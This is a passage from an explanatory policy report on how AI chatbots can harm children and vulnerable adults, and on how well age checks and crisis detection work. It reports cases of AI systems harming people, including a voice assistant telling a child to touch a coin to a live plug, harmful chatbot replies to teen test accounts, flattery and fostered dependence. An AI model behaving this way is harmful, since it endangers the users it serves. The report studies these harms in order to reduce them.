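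They also found that the AI model was the main problem in only 196 incidents (15%). In 779 (59%), the main problem was where or how someone had used the system, or the rules around it. At a school near Baltimore, weapon-detection software mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. This ordinary mistake became dangerous because nobody checked the alert before the police acted. These figures support looking at the use as well as the user, but only tentatively. The two researchers' agreement on what had gone wrong scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

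Because the collection includes only minors, it can't show whether children are harmed more often than adults or in different ways. It also doesn't separate the children by age, so it treats a toddler and a seventeen-year-old the same. Jiao and colleagues want companies to report incidents with the child's age band and say whether the child was using the system. Researchers could then compare a thirteen-year-old's risk with a seventeen-year-old's, if they also knew how many children of each age used the product without incident.

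### What safety tests for children can add

Researchers have also tested chatbots on questions that children might ask. Several collections of test questions appeared in 2025:

- *Safe-Child-LLM*, from some of the same researchers as the incident study, has 200 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, divided between ages 7–12 and 13–17. Its authors found serious weaknesses in leading chatbots.
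- *MinorBench* tried six models with different standing instructions and found large differences in how well they refused unsuitable requests from children.
- *SproutBench* covered three age groups and 47 models. Models that scored higher for interactivity tended to score lower for suitability to the child's age.

In its 2025 test using accounts of fictional 13-year-olds, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, judged more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT replies harmful. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots of December 2026. The link between lively conversation and unsuitable replies may last longer, because companies still have reasons to make their chatbots engaging.

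None of these tests needed a child to take part, but a tester has to think of the right questions. Williams and Scurrell (2026) point out that companies' own testers are mostly adults with technical jobs. A message that a security expert recognises as manipulation may look like friendly conversation to a child.

Tests also measure what a chatbot says but not how users respond. In December 2021 a voice assistant suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to a live plug. An adult would almost certainly have ignored the suggestion, so a company that counted only injuries among adults would have concluded that the product was safe. It would have seen the problem at once if it had read the assistant's replies. Adult use is therefore a good guide to how a chatbot behaves, but it often doesn't show how a child will respond.

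Slow harms are even harder to test for, because scoring single replies can't reveal them. Testers could simulate a month of conversations with a lonely teenager and check whether the chatbot ever encouraged the teenager to call a friend, but they would still have to guess how those conversations would affect a real teenager.

### Which warnings adults could have given

Adult use has revealed more of the risks to children than the argument for studying children directly might suggest. Some adults died after long conversations with chatbots. Others learned less when AI did their exercises, grieved for AI companions they had lost, or found fake nude pictures of themselves online. For several of these harms, evidence from adults was public before the best-known cases involving children.

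Even when someone found a harm, they often failed to act on it. The value of waiting depends on the chance that someone finds the harm multiplied by the chance that they then act on it. If monitoring finds a harm 95% of the time but the company acts on only 80% of what it finds, the combined chance is 76%, which is below the 5/6 (about 83%) needed to justify waiting in the worked example. A company that releases to adults first should therefore say in advance which findings would keep children out.

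Neither better monitoring nor a firmer promise would be enough for harm to social development, because that harm may not happen to adults at all. The evidence on dependence is more mixed. Adults and teenagers both become attached to chatbots, so adults' use can show which designs encourage attachment, but research has not shown whether teenagers become attached faster or find it harder to stop.

| Harm | Who provided the evidence | How soon it appeared | Did it end when use stopped? | Would adult use have given warning? |
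|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Lawsuits and news reports about minors and adults; OpenAI's estimates for all ages together | Weeks to months in the reported cases | Death is permanent; unknown for survivors | Yes, from 2023 |
| Dependence and loneliness | 981 adults in a trial; 3,843 adolescents surveyed twice | Within four weeks in heavy users, though the cause is unclear | Unknown | Partly |
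| Less willingness to repair a quarrel after flattery | 800 adults in one experiment | After one conversation | Unknown | Yes for the immediate effect; unknown for teenagers' habits |
| Learning less | Nearly 1,000 pupils; 120 undergraduates; 52 programmers | Within one lesson for the pupils | Not within 45 days for the undergraduates; unknown for the pupils | Yes, from adults learning something new |
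| Loss of social skills | Mostly single surveys of teenagers | Unknown, possibly years | Unknown | Probably not |
| Distress when access ends | Adult users of Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o; lawyers' concerns about teenagers | At once or within days | It begins when use stops; its length is unknown | Yes, from 2023 |
| Sexual images of children | 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation | Often as soon as the images spread | Often not, because copies remain | Yes, from 2019 at the latest |

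## Whether a company can tell who is vulnerable

A company that wants to release an AI companion to adults before teenagers has to know which users are teenagers. If it also wants to keep the companion from people in a mental-health crisis, it has to know who is in one. Establishing users' ages is hard, and recognising a crisis is much harder.

### Five ways to check an age

Age assurance covers every method of checking or estimating a user's age. The simplest is self-declaration, in which users type in a birth date. It costs almost nothing, but children can get past it by entering a false date.

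A company can also ask for proof of age, such as a passport, and work out the user's age from the date of birth. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C*, by the Age Check Certification Scheme, the British organisation that ran Australia's official trial, calls this a high-assurance method. But a child can borrow a parent's passport, and somebody has to handle the user's identity documents.

Face estimation needs only a selfie. Software predicts the person's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure, without needing to identify them, and the operator can then delete the picture. One company in the Australian trial analysed hand movements instead.

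Another method is to predict age from behaviour. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT considers the age a user gave, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version can correct this with a selfie or an identity document. Most users never have to prove their age, but the system has little data on new accounts.

Finally, a phone or computer can store its user's age range and pass it to each app.

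### California's device signal

California will require this last method from 1 January 2027, under the Digital Age Assurance Act. When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask for the main user's age or birth date. It then sends apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A developer must request the user's bracket when someone downloads and opens its app, and the law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range. Companies that break the law can be fined up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

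The Act doesn't directly restrict what a chatbot may say to a fourteen-year-old. Lawmakers left out such restrictions because federal courts had blocked earlier California laws meant to protect children online. According to California Legislature's *AB 1043* (2025), the signal lets developers comply with other state laws that require age checks.

*California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes a wider move away from age checks by individual sites, partly because of the security risks. A 2025 breach involving the chat service Discord may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Under California's system, an app receives only the user's age bracket.

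Nobody has to verify the age that a user or parent enters, so the signal is still a form of self-declaration. It could work better than the usual kind because a parent may enter the age once, instead of a child entering it in every app. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) describes parents setting the age bracket on devices that their children mainly use. But if a ten-year-old inherits their mother's phone and it is still set up for an adult, the signal will be wrong even though the child hasn't lied. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act, he raised a similar concern about accounts that several family members share.

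Websites are a larger gap. According to *California AB 1043* by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult entertainment industry, lawmakers removed the requirement to make the age signal available to websites. A chatbot company could therefore learn a child's age bracket when the child uses its app, but not when the same child opens the chatbot in a browser.

### Errors near the age limit

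Australia's trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 companies, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The government concluded that age assurance was practical, but the detailed results for face estimation in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) are less encouraging for enforcing an exact age.

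| True age | Judged to be 13 or over | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all children under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

With an age limit of 13, the minimum for most popular chatbots, the software would have admitted nearly two-thirds of twelve-year-olds and turned away almost a quarter of thirteen-year-olds. With a limit of 16, it would have admitted almost three-quarters of fifteen-year-olds.

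The results for 16 make the technology look better than it was because they leave out two companies whose software consistently performed badly. The trial's figures for wrongful rejections are also inconsistent. They are 8.5% of sixteen-year-olds and 2.6% of seventeen-year-olds in the written summary, but 13.9% and 8.7% in the table of results.

The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial team appointed the only peer reviewer and that some members of the trial's advisory group resigned in protest. These are good reasons to be wary of the trial's optimistic conclusions, but they give less reason to doubt the high error rates, which count against those conclusions.

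Companies can reduce the errors by adding a buffer. For a limit of 18, a company might admit people who look at least 21, refuse those who look under 15, and ask everyone in between for other proof of age. Far fewer children then get through, but most eighteen-year-olds have to take a second check. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* finds that such combinations can reduce error rates.

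Accuracy also differed by skin tone, with an average error of 3.0 years for people with the darkest skin and 2.6 for those with the lightest. The gap was acceptable by the trial's standard, a rule of thumb from US employment law, but too few First Nations people took part to judge the results for them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs larger tests. Its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On one set of visa photographs, the best program's average error in estimating age had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. Accuracy varied with sex, region of birth, age and picture quality, and no program was best for everyone. In later results for people aged 18 to 24, one program was wrong by an average of 2.8 years on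 arrest photographs and 10.5 on visa photographs. A company therefore can't assume that a program that is accurate on one kind of picture will be as accurate on selfies taken in poor light.

NIST also tests a rule called Challenge 25, under which anyone who looks younger than 25 must prove their age another way. In the first results, the programs wrongly passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of minors in immigration-office photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A seven-year buffer can work well, but it means asking a great many young adults for documents. NIST's main report doesn't measure whether people can fool the software with make-up or disguises.

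### Sorting a million users

Even a fairly accurate age check can make many mistakes when most users are adults. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are minors, and the check catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 10% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 90,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
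| 900,000 adults | 90,000 | 810,000 |

Half of the people flagged are adults. The check is still useful, because it cuts the share of minors among those treated as adults from 10% to 1.2%. But the company has to decide what to do with the 180,000 people it has flagged.

Suppose the company offers every flagged user a document check. If nine in ten of the flagged adults can prove their age, only 9,000 remain misclassified. If 5% of the flagged minors succeed with someone else's document, another 4,500 get through, bringing the number of minors treated as adults to 14,500. The second check corrects most of the mistakes about adults but adds some new ones about minors.

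A 90% catch rate is also an average across ages, so a check could reach it while catching nearly every eight-year-old and missing a third of seventeen-year-olds. Missing older teenagers matters less if they are almost ready for the product, and more if they are especially exposed to the harm.

### How children keep their accounts

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts is a useful test of whether companies can keep children out. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) by eSafety, the country's online-safety regulator. That figure counts accounts rather than children, so it may include unused accounts and several belonging to the same child.

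eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. Just before the limit took effect, 52.4% had an account on at least one restricted platform that they had used in the previous four weeks. About three months after it took effect, 42.1% did. Of those who still had accounts, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. In addition, 37% had accounts that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said that a check had got their age wrong.

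Deliberate workarounds were less common. About 12% had used a method such as make-up or someone else's identity document, 11% had help from a parent, and 7% had used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. eSafety suggests children had little need for workarounds because keeping an account was easy. If platforms checked everyone, more children might try them.

Some platforms made age checks easier to evade than necessary. At least one invited children who had truthfully said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. Some allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five. If a child under 13 had a 25% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 76% after five attempts and 94% after ten. Attempts with the same face are not independent,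 but better lighting or make-up could change the result.

eSafety also found that some systems for predicting age from behaviour seemed to take months to flag a child with confidence. Parents who reported their own children met other obstacles. Some platforms wanted proof that they really were the parents, such as a lawyer's letter.

*Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July 2026 that testers had opened 50 accounts, giving their age as 16 each time, and that nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. Some platforms might have checked these accounts later, but a child could have used them in the meantime. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a study in which 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months after the age limit began. Some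 of them may not have evaded the limit, because it applies to accounts and children can watch some platforms without one. Meta said in December that the limit had affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year (iTnews, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*).

The fall from 52.4% to 42.1% is a net drop of about a fifth. About a quarter of the original account holders no longer had an account, but some other children had gained one. By the earlier calculation, a limit that keeps out a fifth of children reduces total harm only if secret use is less than 1.25 times as risky as open use. The Australian results give some reason to worry about secrecy, because the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%. However, many of the children who kept their accounts had not hidden anything from the platform,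 which had never asked.

### Distress, psychosis, dementia and dependence

Vulnerability due to age is the easiest kind to check, because a document can prove someone's age and age changes predictably. A person in a crisis has no such document and may be well again in a month.

Companies mainly look for signs of crisis in what people write. OpenAI used software that does this to estimate how many ChatGPT users may be suicidal, psychotic or unusually attached to the chatbot, but it did not publish how often the software was right about an individual user. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, trained staff review signs of acute distress and may alert the parent.

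The check that worked tolerably for age would work very badly for suicide risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a typical week, which is 1,500 in a million. A check that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people at risk and 99,850 others, so only about one flag in 75 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.14%.

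Suicide prediction has the same problem. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) found that, for most of the models that predicted deaths, no more than one in 100 people rated as high-risk later died by suicide. A message describing a plan for tonight is a much stronger sign than a high-risk rating from one of these models, and a chatbot should respond to it whatever the user's general level of risk.

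Psychosis is hard to recognise from a few messages. A user who writes that the television is sending them instructions may be ill, or may be writing a short story. To tell the difference, a company might have to read weeks of conversation, and even then it would lack what a doctor learns from examining the person and talking to their family.

Dementia can affect how people speak, and researchers have tried to detect it from recordings. In a 2020 competition called the ADReSS challenge, the best program correctly sorted about 90% of the test recordings into people with and without Alzheimer's disease. But half of the people recorded had the disease. If only 5% of a chatbot's older users had it, and the program was 90% accurate both for people with the disease and for people without it, about two-thirds of the users it flagged would not have the disease. The people recorded were also all describing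 the same picture, whereas chatbot users talk about anything.

Dependence has no agreed threshold. A company can count hours, but a novelist and an isolated teenager might both use a chatbot for four hours a day. It could look for users who say they can't stop or that they've given up seeing friends, but it would miss those who don't mention it. If someone divides their time between three companies' chatbots, none of the companies will see all of that person's use.

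Detecting other kinds of vulnerability requires much closer monitoring than checking age. A company can check a birth date once, keep only the answer and delete the document. But it has to scan conversations continually, including the most private ones, to notice a crisis, and it may have to keep and compare months of messages to notice dementia or growing dependence. Rules that limit a chatbot's memory, such as New York's for minors, protect privacy but could make these slow changes harder to detect.

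The result is also more sensitive than an age bracket. A record that someone is probably psychotic could harm them if it leaked, or if an employer, an insurer or a hostile spouse obtained it. Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicidal intent in 2017 but excluded the European Union because of the EU's privacy rules.

People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know it might report them. Australia's regulator, eSafety, faced a similar problem with children who complain about bullying on platforms they are too young to use. It promises not to tell the platform that the child is under 16, because the child might otherwise not ask for help.

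One alternative is to let people identify themselves. In Britain, people with a gambling problem can register with GAMSTOP, which bars them from all licensed gambling websites for a period they choose. Similarly, a person who has had psychotic episodes could, while well, ask chatbot companies to turn off flattery and block late-night use. This would involve no surveillance and would respect the person's judgement. It would not help someone having a first episode, or someone with dementia who does not realise that anything is wrong.

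### Privacy, free speech and exclusion

More than 400 computer scientists signed an open letter against age-signal laws like California's, arguing that they would create a surveillance system without effectively keeping children out. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act* replies that a device signal exposes far less data than an identity check at every site. It also warns of complications if lawmakers later combine the signal with more restrictive laws. Both sides have a point, because an age bracket reveals little by itself, but once every device sends one, new restrictions are easy to add.

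The free speech objection to age checks is that people have a right to read and ask questions without first proving who they are. The Electronic Frontier Foundation adds that developers who receive an age signal may restrict teenagers more than any law requires, to avoid being sued. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography websites check ages. That ruling may not justify checks on every chatbot, because states can keep pornography from minors, but most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for them to read.

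Age checks can also shut out people who are entitled to use a product. The Age Check Certification Scheme notes that First Nations people, recent migrants and younger users are less likely to have official identity documents. Estimating age from a person's face gives them another option, but it is less accurate for some of them. Companies can best address this by offering several methods, a way to appeal, and a version that requires no check.

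Excluding adults because of their health is harder to defend. A person with early dementia might rely on a chatbot to remember appointments, and someone with a history of psychosis has as much right as anyone else to use one for help with a tax form. Many would reasonably resent losing access because software had guessed at a diagnosis. A company could avoid much of this problem by having the chatbot respond to what users say, without classifying them. If a user describes a conspiracy among their neighbours, the chatbot can decline to encourage the belief, whether the user is ill, mistaken or writing fiction.

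### Protection until a user shows their age

A company can also start everyone on the protected version and unlock the rest for users who show they are adults. The UK Children's Code offers a similar option to companies unsure of their users' ages, and New York's new law requires this approach for the features it bars.

In the example of a million users, suppose that 60% of the adults bother to prove their age and 5% of the minors pass as adults. Then 5,000 minors would get the full version, half as many as with the first check, but 360,000 adults would stay on the protected version, four times as many as before.

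Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the protected version leaves out. Adults lose nothing of value if a chatbot refuses to explain how to hide an eating disorder. They lose more if it cannot remember what they told it yesterday. Some would hand over an identity document to get that memory back, so a company that withholds more of the useful features will end up collecting more private information.

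Protective defaults also help adults whom no check would identify, such as a 40-year-old man in the first days of a psychotic episode. But he can pass an age check, and would then get the flattering version. Protections meant for people like him therefore have to stay on after the age check.
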